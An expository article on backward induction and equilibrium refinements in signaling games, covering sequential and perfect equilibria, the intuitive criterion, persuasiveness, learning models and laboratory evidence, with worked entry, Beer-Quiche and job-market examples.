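# Backward induction equilibria and the robustness axioms they fail in signaling games

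## Games, beliefs and what a solution is

Game theory studies situations in which one person's best choice depends on what other people choose. Backward induction is its oldest method for situations that unfold over time. The analyst starts at the last decision, works out what a rational player would do there, then moves to the decision before it, taking the later choice as given. Ernst Zermelo used this method in 1912. From the 1960s on, game theorists tried to extend it to games in which players do not see everything that happened before their turn. Signaling games, where one player knows something that another has to infer from behaviour, are a prominent example.

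### A small game with an empty threat

A rival is deciding whether to open a shop in a town that already has a chain store. If he stays out, he gets a payoff of 1 and the chain's owner gets 3. If he enters, the owner chooses between fighting, which leaves both with 0, and yielding, which gives him 3 and her 1. The payoffs come from van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), and the story comes from the economist Reinhard Selten.

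Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each fork, or node, belongs to a player, each branch is a move, and each endpoint carries one payoff per player. A strategy is a complete plan: it names a move for every point at which the player might have to act, including points that the player expects never to reach. A mixed strategy picks among such plans at random. Listing every combination of plans with its payoffs gives the normal form of the game. Here the rival's payoff comes first:

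| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enter | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. "Enter, Yield" is one. "Stay out, Fight" is another, because a rival who expects a fight does better by staying out, and an owner who expects no entry loses nothing by planning to fight. But her threat is empty. If the rival entered, she would get 0 from fighting and 1 from yielding, so she would yield. Backward induction starts with that comparison, so it leaves only "Enter, Yield".

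Weak dominance also rules out the threat, without using the game tree. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. Yielding weakly dominates fighting, so fighting violates admissibility, the requirement that nobody use a weakly dominated strategy.

The two ideas are still different, as a game in Hillas and Kohlberg's *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (1996) shows. Player 1 can take a sure 5 or go on to a second stage in which every equilibrium gives her 6, 7 or 8. No strategy in the normal form is dominated. But in one Nash equilibrium she takes the 5 because she expects player 2 to randomize in the second stage in a way that would give her at most 4. Player 2 does not randomize that way in any equilibrium of the second stage, so backward induction rejects this Nash equilibrium. Selten's formal version of the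 principle, subgame perfect equilibrium (1965), requires play to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that could stand alone as a game. When players see all earlier moves and the payoffs contain no ties, there is exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium.

Not everyone accepts backward induction, even in games where everyone sees every move. Suppose the owner has shops in a string of towns and meets a new rival in each, in turn. In the last town she has no later rivals to deter, so she yields. The rival in the town before knows that a fight would therefore deter nobody, so he enters too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Yet most people feel that she would fight early on to scare off the rest. Philip Reny and others object that the argument requires players to go on expecting rational behaviour from someone who has just done what no rational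 player would do. Robert Aumann replied in 1995 with a proof that, in games where everyone sees every move, common knowledge of rationality does imply backward induction. Others changed the model by adding a tiny probability that the owner prefers fighting. Rivals cannot observe whether she does, and deterrence becomes rational while many towns remain.

### Hidden moves and beliefs

That last change adds hidden information to the game, and simple backward induction no longer works. A smaller change to the first game shows why. The rival can now enter in one of two ways, cheaply or in force, and the owner sees only that he has entered. Her two nodes therefore form one information set, a group of nodes that the player moving there cannot tell apart.

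| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enter cheaply | -1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Enter in force | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

After entry, the owner prefers to fight a cheap entrant (2 against 1) and to yield to a strong one (1 against 0). If she puts probability μ on cheap entry, fighting is worth 2μ and yielding is worth 1, so she fights when μ is above one half. Her best move depends on this belief, so the analyst cannot settle the last decision before looking at the earlier ones. Subgame perfection does not help either, since no subgame can start at her move without splitting her information set. Hillas and Kohlberg make this point with a game of the same structure.

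When the rival enters with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines her belief. If he enters cheaply with probability *c* and in force with probability *f*, then μ = *c*/(*c* + *f*). If he is certain to stay out, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The information set is then off-path, meaning that equilibrium play reaches it with probability zero, even though her plan there keeps him out.

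In *Sequential Equilibria* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson dealt with the gap by making beliefs part of the solution. Their solution is a pair made up of a strategy for each player and a belief at each information set about which node play has reached. The pair is a sequential equilibrium if it is sequentially rational and consistent. Sequential rationality requires that, at each of his information sets, a player's plan is optimal for the rest of the game, given his beliefs there and the others' strategies. Consistency requires a sequence of strategy combinations that converges to the pair's strategies and generates beliefs that converge to the pair's beliefs. Each combination in the sequence must give every move positive probability, so that Bayes' rule works at every information set.

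Suppose the rival in the entry example enters cheaply by mistake with probability *a*ε and in force by mistake with probability *b*ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the belief that an entrant came in cheaply stays at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Choosing *a* and *b* gives any belief strictly between 0 and 1, and mistakes of different orders of magnitude give 0 and 1. So "Stay out, Fight" is a sequential equilibrium, supported by a belief that an entrant probably came in cheaply. This belief is strange, because entering in force always gives the rival a payoff exactly 1 higher than entering cheaply, but consistency does not exclude it.

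Consistency restricts beliefs more in longer games. Wolitzky (2024), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, points out that all players' beliefs must come from the same sequence of slips, and that slips must be independent across players and information sets. It is less clear whether these requirements are natural. Kreps and Wilson argued that a surprised player could always explain consistent beliefs by some alternative hypothesis about how everyone had been playing. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is false in general. Van Damme responds that the problem lay in the idea of a player reassessing the game midway, and that consistency can be justified in other ways.

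### Equilibria built on mistakes

Three related concepts use the slips themselves, which game theorists call trembles.

Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (1975) requires each player's choice to be optimal against some sequence of trembles, or small probabilities of mistakes, as they shrink to zero, and not only in the limit. In a game tree, a player also takes his own possible future mistakes into account, so he may reject a good plan because he might fail to carry it out.

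Van Damme introduced quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984. In such an equilibrium, each player replies optimally at every information set to the others' trembles and ignores his own. A quasi-perfect equilibrium never contains a weakly dominated strategy, whereas an extensive-form perfect equilibrium sometimes does.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) is a limit of play in which players make mistakes, but if one strategy does worse than another, its probability is at most a vanishing fraction of the other's. Myerson defined it on the normal form, but it yields quasi-perfect and sequential play in every game tree with that normal form.

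In the modified entry game, "Stay out, Fight" is perfect and quasi-perfect but not proper. The first two definitions require only one sequence of trembles that makes fighting optimal, and trembles in which cheap entry is the more common mistake do so. Properness requires the probability of cheap entry, the worse mistake, to become negligible relative to that of forceful entry. The owner then believes she faces a strong entrant and yields.

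### Signaling games

In a signaling game, chance first draws the type of one player, the sender, from known probabilities. The sender learns the type and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and responds. Both payoffs may depend on type, signal and response. If type *t* has prior probability *p*(*t*) and sends signal *m* with probability *s*(*m*|*t*), the receiver's belief after *m* is

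μ(*t*|*m*) = *p*(*t*)*s*(*m*|*t*) / Σ *p*(*t*′)*s*(*m*|*t*′),

where the sum runs over all types *t*′. For a signal that no type sends, the denominator is zero, and by the argument from the entry game some pattern of trembles yields any belief whatever about who sent it.

The definitions here apply to finite games, since a game with infinitely many actions may have no sequential equilibrium. Van Damme describes a signaling game with types 0 and 2, equally likely, in which the sender picks a number *x* between 0 and 2 and the receiver then picks *y* in the same range. The sender gets (*x* − *t*)(*y* − *t*), where *t* is the sender's type, and the receiver gets (1 − *x*)*y*. The receiver's best reply is 2 when *x* is below 1 and 0 when it is above. Type 0 therefore wants *x* as close to 1 as possible from below, and type 2 from above. Type 0 has a best choice only if the receiver answers *x*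 = 1 with 2, and type 2 only if the receiver answers it with 0. The receiver sees only *x* and must answer both types the same way, so at least one type has no best choice and the game has no sequential equilibrium.

### Solutions that are sets

In the first entry game, the rival gets 3(1 − *q*) from entering if the owner fights with probability *q*, and 1 from staying out, so staying out is a best response whenever *q* is at least two thirds. This gives an interval of Nash equilibria in which the rival stays out, and they differ only in what the owner would do if the rival entered. The interval is a component, meaning a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria, in which one can move continuously from any member to any other. "Enter, Yield" is a component by itself.

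*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Govindan and Wilson, 2025) defines a solution as a closed, connected set of Nash equilibria, and a solution concept as a rule that picks one or more such sets for every game. One reason for using sets is that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1986 that no rule picking single equilibria can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Hillas and Kohlberg also suggest, in an interpretation they admit is sketchy, that a rival who stays out needs to know only that a fight is likely enough to deter him. Nothing in his situation determines whether that probability, *q*, is 0.7 or 0.9, so a theory that gives a single value is more precise than the game justifies.

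A set-valued solution is of little use for prediction if its members produce different outcomes, where an outcome is the probability distribution over the ends of the tree that an equilibrium produces. Kreps and Wilson proved in 1982 that, for any given tree, there are only finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes for almost all payoffs. *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes* (Govindan and Wilson, 2001) gives short proofs using elementary semi-algebraic geometry. Games whose payoffs avoid the negligible set of exceptions are called generic. Because the outcome varies continuously with the strategies, it could change within a connected set of equilibria only by passing through infinitely many values. Every connected set of equilibria in a generic game therefore has a single outcome.

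The condition excludes, for example, the same game with the rival's payoff from successful entry lowered from 3 to 1, which is what he gets by staying out. If the owner yields, the rival is indifferent between entering and staying out, so there is an equilibrium for every probability of entry from 0 to 1. These equilibria form one connected set with a continuum of outcomes. The continuum disappears at a payoff of 1.01 or 0.99.

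The guarantee holds when the game tree has perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they knew or did, and payoffs can vary separately at every endpoint. It does not extend to all games in which different strategy combinations can lead to the same outcomes. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms* (Govindan and McLennan, 2001) gives a counterexample to finiteness for such games with three or more players.

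Game theorists test the robustness of solutions in two ways. One is to add small trembles and check whether the perturbed game has an equilibrium near the original. The other is to change how the game is written without changing anything the players can achieve. Suppose the rival's table gains a row, "toss a coin between staying out and entering", with payoffs (0.5, 1.5) against Fight and (2, 2) against Yield. He could already toss a coin, so the row adds nothing to what he can do. Pahl and Pimienta (2024), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, call two games equivalent if deleting every such redundant strategy leaves the same table, the reduced normal form. Invariance requires equivalent games to have the same solutions.

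Backward induction does not guarantee robustness. In signaling games, many sequential equilibria survive only because the analyst may choose trembles that support them, or because the game tree is drawn one way rather than another. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) proposed a robust solution, the KM-stable set, but some KM-stable sets contain no sequential equilibrium. A KM-stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that, for every small tremble, the perturbed game has an equilibrium near the set.

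## What sequential rationality leaves open in a signaling game

Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 paper contains a small signaling game, which they credit to Kreps, with two very different sequential equilibrium outcomes. One of them can be supported only if the analyst chooses trembles that favor it.

A sender learns whether she is Weak, which has probability 0.1, or Strong, which has probability 0.9. She then sends a weak signal or a strong one. Either type can send either signal, but a false signal costs her 1. The Entrant sees the signal but not the type, and he fights or retreats. A fight costs the sender 2. The Entrant gains 1 from fighting Weak, loses 1 from fighting Strong, and gets 0 if he retreats. With the sender's payoff first:

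| | Entrant fights | Entrant retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sends the weak signal | -2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak sends the strong signal | -3, 1 | -1, 0 |
| Strong sends the weak signal | -3, -1 | -1, 0 |
| Strong sends the strong signal | -2, -1 | 0, 0 |

Most economists know this game as Beer-Quiche, from a 1987 paper by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. In that version the sender is surly or a wimp, has beer or quiche for breakfast, and may then face a duel. The payoffs differ from those above only by constants that don't affect anyone's choices, so results about one game also apply to the other.

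### Both types send the same signal

Let *x* be the probability that the Entrant fights after a strong signal and *y* the probability that he fights after a weak one. Weak gets -2*y* from the weak signal and -1 - 2*x* from the strong one, so she lies only if *y* - *x* is at least 1/2. Strong gets -2*x* from the strong signal and -1 - 2*y* from the weak one, so she lies only if *x* - *y* is at least 1/2. These conditions cannot both hold, so at most one type lies.

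The types cannot both tell the truth either. If they did, the Entrant would fight after every weak signal and retreat after every strong one, and Weak would do better by lying. A type also cannot lie only some of the time. If Weak did, only Weak would send the weak signal, so the Entrant would always fight after it. At least 90% of strong signals would come from Strong, so he would always retreat after those, and Weak would want to lie every time. If Strong lied some of the time, only Strong would send the strong signal, so the Entrant would retreat after it and she would have no reason to lie.

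So in every equilibrium both types send the same signal. The Entrant learns nothing from it, and fighting is worth 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8 to him, so he retreats. What he would do after the other signal keeps both types in line. There are two components:

- In the strong-signal component, both types send the strong signal, and the Entrant would fight after a weak signal with probability at least 1/2. Strong gets 0 and Weak gets -1.
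- In the weak-signal component, both types send the weak signal, and the Entrant would fight after a strong signal with probability at least 1/2. Strong gets -1 and Weak gets 0.

The Entrant is willing to fight after an off-path signal only if he believes with probability at least 1/2 that Weak sent it. This belief is natural in the strong-signal component, where the off-path signal is the weak one. It is odd in the weak-signal component, because nine senders in ten are Strong and the off-path signal is the one that Strong sends at no cost.

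### The usual tests accept both components

Sequential equilibrium does not rule out the odd belief, because every off-path belief in a signaling game arises from some pattern of trembles. Every equilibrium in either component is therefore sequential.

Every one of these equilibria is also trembling-hand perfect. Suppose Weak sends the off-path signal by mistake with probability *a* and Strong does so with probability *b*. Fighting is then a best reply if 0.1*a* is at least 0.9*b*, that is, if Weak makes this mistake at least nine times as often as Strong. If she makes it exactly nine times as often, the Entrant is indifferent, and any probability of fighting is a best reply. When that probability is above 1/2, both types strictly prefer their equilibrium signal, so small mistakes by the Entrant do not change their choice. When it is exactly 1/2, one type is indifferent, and trembles that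 raise the probability slightly are enough to keep her from deviating.

Properness is less clear-cut, because it compares how much the same player loses from different mistakes. If Weak and Strong count as two separate players, each has only one possible mistake, so there is nothing to compare and every equilibrium in both components is proper. If the sender is a single player who makes a plan before learning her type, each type's loss is weighted by the probability of that type. Suppose that, in the weak-signal component, the Entrant would certainly fight after a strong signal. Weak would lose 3 by mistakenly sending that signal and Strong would lose 1, and the weighted losses are 0.3 and 0.9. Because Strong's mistake has the larger weighted loss, properness requires it to be far rarer than Weak's. The Entrant is therefore right to conclude that he faces Weak, and the equilibrium is proper.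 Most equilibria in which he fights with a probability below 1 are not proper, but each component still contains a proper equilibrium, so properness does not rule out either outcome.

### Trembles that break the weak-signal component

All these definitions require only that some favourable trembles exist. Suppose instead that both types send the strong signal by mistake 1% of the time. Ninety percent of strong signals then come from Strong, so the Entrant retreats. Even if Weak makes this mistake five times as often as Strong, the Entrant assigns probability 0.64 to facing Strong and still retreats. Strong then prefers to send the strong signal on purpose, so the equilibrium fails.

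Small changes in the players' strategies cannot restore the equilibrium. To make the Entrant willing to fight, Weak would have to send the strong signal more often than she does by mistake. She never does so deliberately, because the weak signal gives her about 0 and the strong signal at best -1. Extra strong signals from Strong would make the Entrant even less willing to fight. Whenever Weak trembles less than nine times as often as Strong, the perturbed game has no equilibrium near the weak-signal component, however small the trembles are. The component is not robust, in the sense that it survives some trembles but not others.

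The same arithmetic applies to the strong-signal component: the Entrant fights after a weak signal only if Weak sends it at least nine times as often as Strong. Here, though, Weak can deliberately send it often enough to reach that ratio. Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, describe the general mechanism: a type who is indifferent between her equilibrium signal and the off-path one can sometimes send the off-path signal on purpose and so move the receiver's belief. Suppose both types send the weak signal by mistake 1% of the time. If the Entrant fights after it with a probability just above 1/2, Weak is indifferent between the signals, and she can send the weak one 9% of the time in total. Weak and Strong then account for equal numbers of weak signals (0.1 × 9% and 0.9 × 1%), and the Entrant is willing to mix. As the mistakes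 shrink, so does the 9%, and play approaches the equilibrium in which he fights with probability exactly 1/2. If Weak makes the mistake more than nine times as often as Strong, the Entrant fights without Weak having to send the signal deliberately. So whatever the trembles are, there is an equilibrium close to one in the strong-signal component.

Govindan and Wilson's requirement that solutions withstand the addition of irrelevant strategies and players also eliminates the weak-signal component.

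### The intuitive criterion

The tremble calculation does not determine which mistakes are plausible. Cho and Kreps proposed using the payoffs to decide. Under their intuitive criterion, the receiver treats an off-path signal as a deliberate choice and considers which types of sender could have hoped to gain from it. This is a simple form of forward induction, the principle that players should look for a sensible purpose behind an unexpected move.

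The test has two steps. Let *u\**(*t*) be what type *t* gets in the proposed equilibrium, and take an off-path signal *m*. The first step collects the types that could possibly do as well by sending *m*:

*D* = { *t* : *u\**(*t*) ≤ the most that *t* can get from *m* }.

The maximum is over all replies that are optimal for the receiver under some belief. In the second step, the receiver puts probability only on types in *D*. The equilibrium fails if some type *t* in *D* would then get more than *u\**(*t*) even from the worst remaining reply.

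In the weak-signal component, Weak gets 0 and can get at most -1 from a strong signal, so she is not in *D*. Strong gets -1 and could get 0, so she is in *D*. If the Entrant is sure he faces Strong, he retreats, so Strong gains 1 and the equilibrium fails. In the strong-signal component, only Weak could gain from a weak signal. But if the Entrant is sure he faces Weak, he fights, so Weak gets -2 instead of -1 and the equilibrium passes.

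Cho and Kreps presented the reasoning as a speech that the sender implicitly makes by deviating. Strong in effect tells the Entrant to believe her, because Weak could only lose by sending this signal. They also warned that the criterion was "not completely intuitive" and reported Joseph Stiglitz's objection that the speech also changes the meaning of the other signal.

In *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, Zeng (2025) works through the objection in a simple version of Michael Spence's 1973 job market model. A worker's productivity is 1 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise. The worker chooses an amount of education *m*, which costs *m* divided by productivity and has no effect on output. Firms see only the education and pay the productivity they expect. In the best separating equilibrium, low types get no education and a wage of 1, while high types choose *m* = 1 and get a wage of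 2, or 1.5 after the cost of education. In a pooling equilibrium, nobody gets any education and everybody earns 2 - *p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, so that pooling gives everyone 1.9, and a worker unexpectedly chooses *m* = 0.15. A low type would get at most 2 - 0.15 = 1.85, which is less than 1.9, but a high type could get 2 - 0.075 = 1.925. According to the intuitive criterion, firms should conclude that the worker is a high type and pay 2, so pooling fails. But if high types all choose 0.15, a worker with no education must be a low type and will earn 1. Low types will then want to choose 0.15 too, since 1.85 is better than 1. Firms that foresee this will pay only 1.9 at *m* = 0.15, which leaves a high type with 1.825, less than under pooling. The criterion nevertheless rejects pooling for every value of *p*, and selects an outcome that is worse for both types when low types are rare.

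The criterion is flawed because it revises the belief after the off-path signal but not the belief after the equilibrium signal. Correcting this does not change the result in the entry-signaling game. If Strong leaves the weak-signal component, a weak signal reveals Weak and the Entrant fights, so Weak switches to the strong signal too. The Entrant then faces nine Strong senders for each Weak one and still retreats. Strong gets 0 instead of -1, so she gains from deviating even after everyone has adjusted. In the job market, the high type gains from deviating only if the low type keeps sending the equilibrium signal, but the low type deviates too.

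### Comparing whole equilibria

Zeng turns this reasoning into a criterion called persuasiveness, which compares complete equilibria. Given a proposed equilibrium and a challenger, it starts from a signal that some types send in the challenger. At least one of these types must strictly prefer the challenger. Those who do at least as well in the challenger switch to it, and the receiver then removes them from his beliefs about the signals in the proposed equilibrium. If the remaining senders of the signal, taken one after another in some order, can now do no better by staying, they switch too, and the challenger is more persuasive.

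In the entry-signaling game, the test supports a move from the weak-signal component to the strong-signal component, but not the reverse. Strong prefers the strong-signal component, so she moves first. A weak signal then identifies Weak, who gets -2 if she stays and -1 if she follows, so she follows. In the opposite direction, Weak prefers the weak-signal component and moves first. A strong signal then identifies Strong, and the Entrant retreats after it, so Strong keeps her payoff of 0 by staying and has no reason to follow.

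The undefeated equilibrium of George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite (1993), an earlier attempt to answer Stiglitz, does not separate the two components. A challenger defeats an equilibrium only if every type who sends the signal in the challenger prefers the challenger. The Weak type does not, so both components survive. Persuasiveness rules out one of them because it allows for types who switch signals only after other types have switched.

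In the two-type job market, persuasiveness selects pooling when *p* is at most one half. Above one half, high types prefer separation, and persuasiveness selects it. Zeng proves that in a broad class of games like this one, where higher types lose less by sending high signals, the most persuasive equilibrium exists and is unique up to the sender's payoffs.

Outside that class the comparison can go in circles. One of Zeng's examples has three equally likely types and three equilibria, in each of which two types send a common signal and the third takes a safe exit worth 2:

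| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium A | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Equilibrium B | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Equilibrium C | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Types 1 and 3 send the common signal in A, and both do better there than in B. Types 1 and 2 likewise prefer B to C, and types 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each equilibrium is more persuasive than one of the others, so none of the three is the most persuasive. Zeng suggests that the players may then settle on a fourth equilibrium, in which every type takes the exit and gets 2. This is plausible because the receiver has reason to distrust all three signals, but the fourth equilibrium is the least persuasive in the game. Zeng leaves open how far the suggestion generalizes.

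### Learning which signals work

Another approach is to explain where off-path beliefs come from. If players reach an equilibrium by trial and error, some senders will have tried the off-path signals, and the receiver's beliefs will reflect which types did.

Fudenberg and He (2016), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, start with an example in which the intuitive criterion does not help. A sender, equally likely to be a high or a low type, either stays out and gets 0 or goes in. If she goes in, the receiver answers Up or Down. The high type gets 2 from Up and -2 from Down, and the low type gets 1 and -3. The receiver prefers Up if he thinks the sender is a high type with probability above 1/3. There is an equilibrium in which both types stay out because the receiver would answer Down. It passes the intuitive criterion, which does not restrict the receiver's belief here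 because both types would gain from Up. But this equilibrium requires the receiver to treat going in as evidence of a low type, even though the high type always gets 1 more from going in than the low type does.

Now suppose the three of them play repeatedly. Each type starts out expecting Down more than Up, and learns how the receiver responds only in periods when she goes in. If the senders care only about the current period, both stay out forever and learn nothing. Patient senders also consider that a trial that fails today may reveal something useful for later. The best policy for each type is to go in as long as her Gittins index for going in is positive. This index measures the value of an option, including what a player can learn from trying it.

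The argument against staying out has three steps. First, two types with the same experience have the same beliefs, and the high type's index is always higher by 1, so she never gives up before the low type does. Second, as the high type becomes more patient, the number of times she is willing to enter grows without limit. Third, a receiver who has seen enough entries, at least as many by the high type as by the low type, believes that an entrant is a high type with probability above 1/3 and answers Up. From then on the high type always enters. With one set of starting beliefs, play ends in the unappealing equilibrium if the senders are completely impatient, but avoids it if their discount factor is at least 0.92.

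Fudenberg and He's full model has large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random, live for a long but uncertain time and learn only from their own encounters. They call a signal more compatible with one type than with another if it is strictly optimal for the first type whenever it is weakly optimal for the second. They prove that the more compatible type sends the signal at least as often over a lifetime as the other type, whatever the receivers do.

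In the entry-signaling game, the strong signal is more compatible with Strong than with Weak. Weak is willing to send it only if *y* - *x* is at least 1/2, while Strong strictly prefers it whenever *x* - *y* is below 1/2. Strong therefore experiments with the strong signal at least as often as Weak does, but the weak-signal component survives only if Weak sends it nine times as often as Strong. Most long-lived Entrants will learn that Strong is at least as likely after a strong signal as under the prior, and will retreat. Fudenberg and He conclude that the weak-signal component, which in the Beer-Quiche version is the equilibrium where everyone eats quiche, cannot be a steady state when senders are patient and players live long enough.

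This gives the analyst a reason to prefer some trembles to others, but that reason depends on the senders' patience. Fudenberg and He also cite a 2006 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that patient, rational players who are learning a game may experiment too little to reach backward induction, even when everyone sees every move.

### What people do in the laboratory

Banks and colleagues ran 13 experimental sessions with students at Caltech, Arizona and Pennsylvania and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each round, the experimenters paired six people randomly and anonymously over a computer network. Each sender learned which of two equally likely types she was and chose one of three messages, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. A game usually lasted ten rounds. Players received 25 cents a point, minus a fixed 5 dollars, and earned about 20 dollars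 on average.

Six of the games had two equilibria in which both types send the same message, one more refined than the other. The game that tested the intuitive criterion resembles the entry-signaling game, with an extra message that neither equilibrium uses. In the less refined equilibrium, the first type gets 3 and the second gets 2. By deviating to the other equilibrium's message, the first type can get at most 2 and the second can get 3. The receiver's threat is a best reply only if he believes there is at least a 2/3 probability that the message came from the first type.

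The other games tested sequential equilibrium and several stricter rules. Under divinity, which Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed in 1987, if one type gains from a signal whenever another does, the receiver cannot lower the first type's odds relative to the second. Universal divinity puts all the weight on types like the first. The "never a weak best response" rule excludes a type if another type would strictly gain whenever that type is indifferent. Stability is Kohlberg and Mertens's concept. The table gives the share of outcomes that matched each of the two equilibria. The rest matched neither.

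| Requirement that only the more refined equilibrium meets | More refined, rounds 1–5 | Less refined, rounds 1–5 | More refined, rounds 6–10 | Less refined, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 63% | 12% | 73% | 22% |
| Intuitive criterion | 53% | 13% | 68% | 3% |
| Divinity | 37% | 22% | 43% | 10% |
| Universal divinity | 28% | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| Never a weak best response | 30% | 35% | 20% | 43% |
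| Stability | 59% | 13% | 56% | 6% |

The intuitive criterion predicts play well in the game that tests it. When one group played that game for 20 rounds, every outcome in the last ten matched the intuitive equilibrium. But the other rows make it hard to credit the criterion for this. Because the requirements are nested, the more refined equilibrium in each game is stable, so people drawn to stable equilibria would have chosen it in every game. In three of the games, players chose it only about a third of the time.

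Senders made most of the departures from equilibrium, tending to send the message with the higher apparent payoff for their type. In rounds 6 to 10 of the intuitive-criterion game, 90% of senders of the type that gains from the intuitive message sent it, compared with 50% of the other type. Receivers seldom chose bad replies to senders' actual behavior.

Later experiments suggest that the path of learning matters more than the refinement. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. Play adjusted differently, and the less refined equilibrium could become more common. According to *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, Brandts and Holt's account of how players form beliefs predicts the direction in which people switch strategies,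 but not how fast.

*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* tests the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion in markets where firms know more than their investors and can burn money as a signal. The reasoning often made poor predictions when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. Stiglitz's objection concerns the same kind of case.

### When there is nothing to choose from

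All of these methods assume that a sequential equilibrium exists. Every finite game has one, but van Damme's game with a continuum of signals does not. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, trace this failure to information that changes abruptly when behaviour changes slightly.

In that game the two types want to send numbers just below and just above 1. The receiver can answer these numbers differently however small the gap between them, but can't answer the types differently if both send 1. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the sender avoids numbers near 1 because the receiver's answers to them would be bad for the sender. This equilibrium fails the requirement that the receiver's answers be optimal after every number.

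Greinecker and colleagues prove that sequential equilibria exist if players observe each other's choices only through noise and the probabilities of what they observe vary continuously with those choices. Their result does not cover games in which a player picks from a continuum and others see the choice exactly, as firms see education in Spence's job market model. Roger Myerson and Philip Reny (2020) proposed a definition for a wider class of infinite games, but some of its solutions are distributions over outcomes that no actual strategies produce.

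## Signals sent in several rounds: when imitation defeats a rule about beliefs

When a sender acts more than once, as a buyer does while haggling, the receiver has to revise his beliefs more than once. Analysts of such games often add a rule to sequential equilibrium that a player who has become certain of another's type may not change his mind later. This rule is called "never dissuaded once convinced" or, more technically, the support restriction. The support of a belief is the set of types to which it gives positive probability, and under the restriction this set can shrink during play but never grow.

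### Why the rule is attractive

If the receiver gives a type probability zero and then sees a signal he thought possible, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero, because it multiplies zero by the chance that the type would send the signal. The rule about beliefs therefore matters only after a signal he thought impossible, where Bayes' rule gives no answer. *Only Time Will Tell* (2020), which studies signaling over time, defends the rule even in this case. It argues that evidence accumulates and the receiver never forgets it, so he still has his reason for ruling out the type.

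The restriction also has a practical justification. Van Damme (1991) explains in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* that it lets analysts solve a long game by dynamic programming, with the current belief standing in for everything that has happened so far. Once the receiver is certain, the rest of the game has no hidden information and is usually much easier to solve. Perfect sequential equilibrium, which Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed in 1986 and which applied economists often use, includes the restriction.

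Bargaining was a natural setting for studying signals sent in several rounds, because theorists had begun to model time explicitly there in the 1980s, as Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) do in *Bargaining and markets*. In a 1985 model by Ariel Rubinstein, two players divide a dollar by making offers in turn. Suppose each round of delay costs player 1 ten cents, and costs player 2 twenty cents if she is weak or five cents if she is strong. Only player 2 knows which she is. Player 1 would get the whole dollar against an opponent known to be weak, but only five cents against one known to be strong.

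Rubinstein assumed that once player 1 is certain of his opponent's type, he stays certain. Even so, the model has many equilibria. If player 1 initially thinks the two types are equally likely, both types accept a demand of 20 cents in one equilibrium and 80 cents in another. Each equilibrium depends on player 1 concluding from an unexpected counter-offer that player 2 is weak. Under Rubinstein's rule, he would keep that belief even if a strong player 2 then turned down fifty offers in a row.

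### A candidate who can prove herself

A small hiring game, constructed as an illustration, shows that the restriction can leave no equilibrium at all. The sender is Strong with probability 0.4 and Weak with probability 0.6. If she chooses Out, the game ends and both players get 0. Choosing In gives Strong 1 and costs Weak 2. Strong can then prove her ability at a cost of 3, and Weak cannot. The receiver sees everything except the type, and he either hires the sender or turns her away. The job is worth 10 to either type, and the receiver gains 1 from hiring Strong and loses 1 from hiring Weak. With the sender's payoff first:

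| | Receiver hires | Receiver does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Strong chooses In and Prove | 8, 1 | -2, 0 |
| Strong chooses In without proof | 11, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Weak chooses In | 8, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Either type chooses Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Strong always chooses In, since it gives her at least 1. If she proves her ability, the receiver knows her type and hires her, so she gets 8. Let *h* be the probability that the receiver hires a sender who offers no proof. Strong gets 1 + 10*h* without proof, so she proves her ability when *h* is below 0.7. Weak gets 10*h* - 2 from In, so she enters when *h* is above 0.2.

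| *h* | Strong | Weak | Senders without proof | Receiver's best reply to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | In, no proof | In | 40% Strong | Do not hire |
| Exactly 0.7 | In, may or may not prove | In | At most 40% Strong | Do not hire |
| Between 0.2 and 0.7 | In and Prove | In | All Weak | Do not hire |
| Exactly 0.2, Weak sometimes enters | In and Prove | In or Out | All Weak | Do not hire |
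| At most 0.2, Weak stays out | In and Prove | Out | None | Depends on his belief |

In the first four rows the receiver's best reply is never to hire, which contradicts the value of *h* that led to it. Only the last row is consistent. So the game has one sequential equilibrium outcome: Strong chooses In and Prove, and Weak chooses Out. (There is also a Nash equilibrium in which Strong skips the proof and Weak enters two times in three. It relies on an empty threat to turn away a proven Strong candidate at least half the time.)

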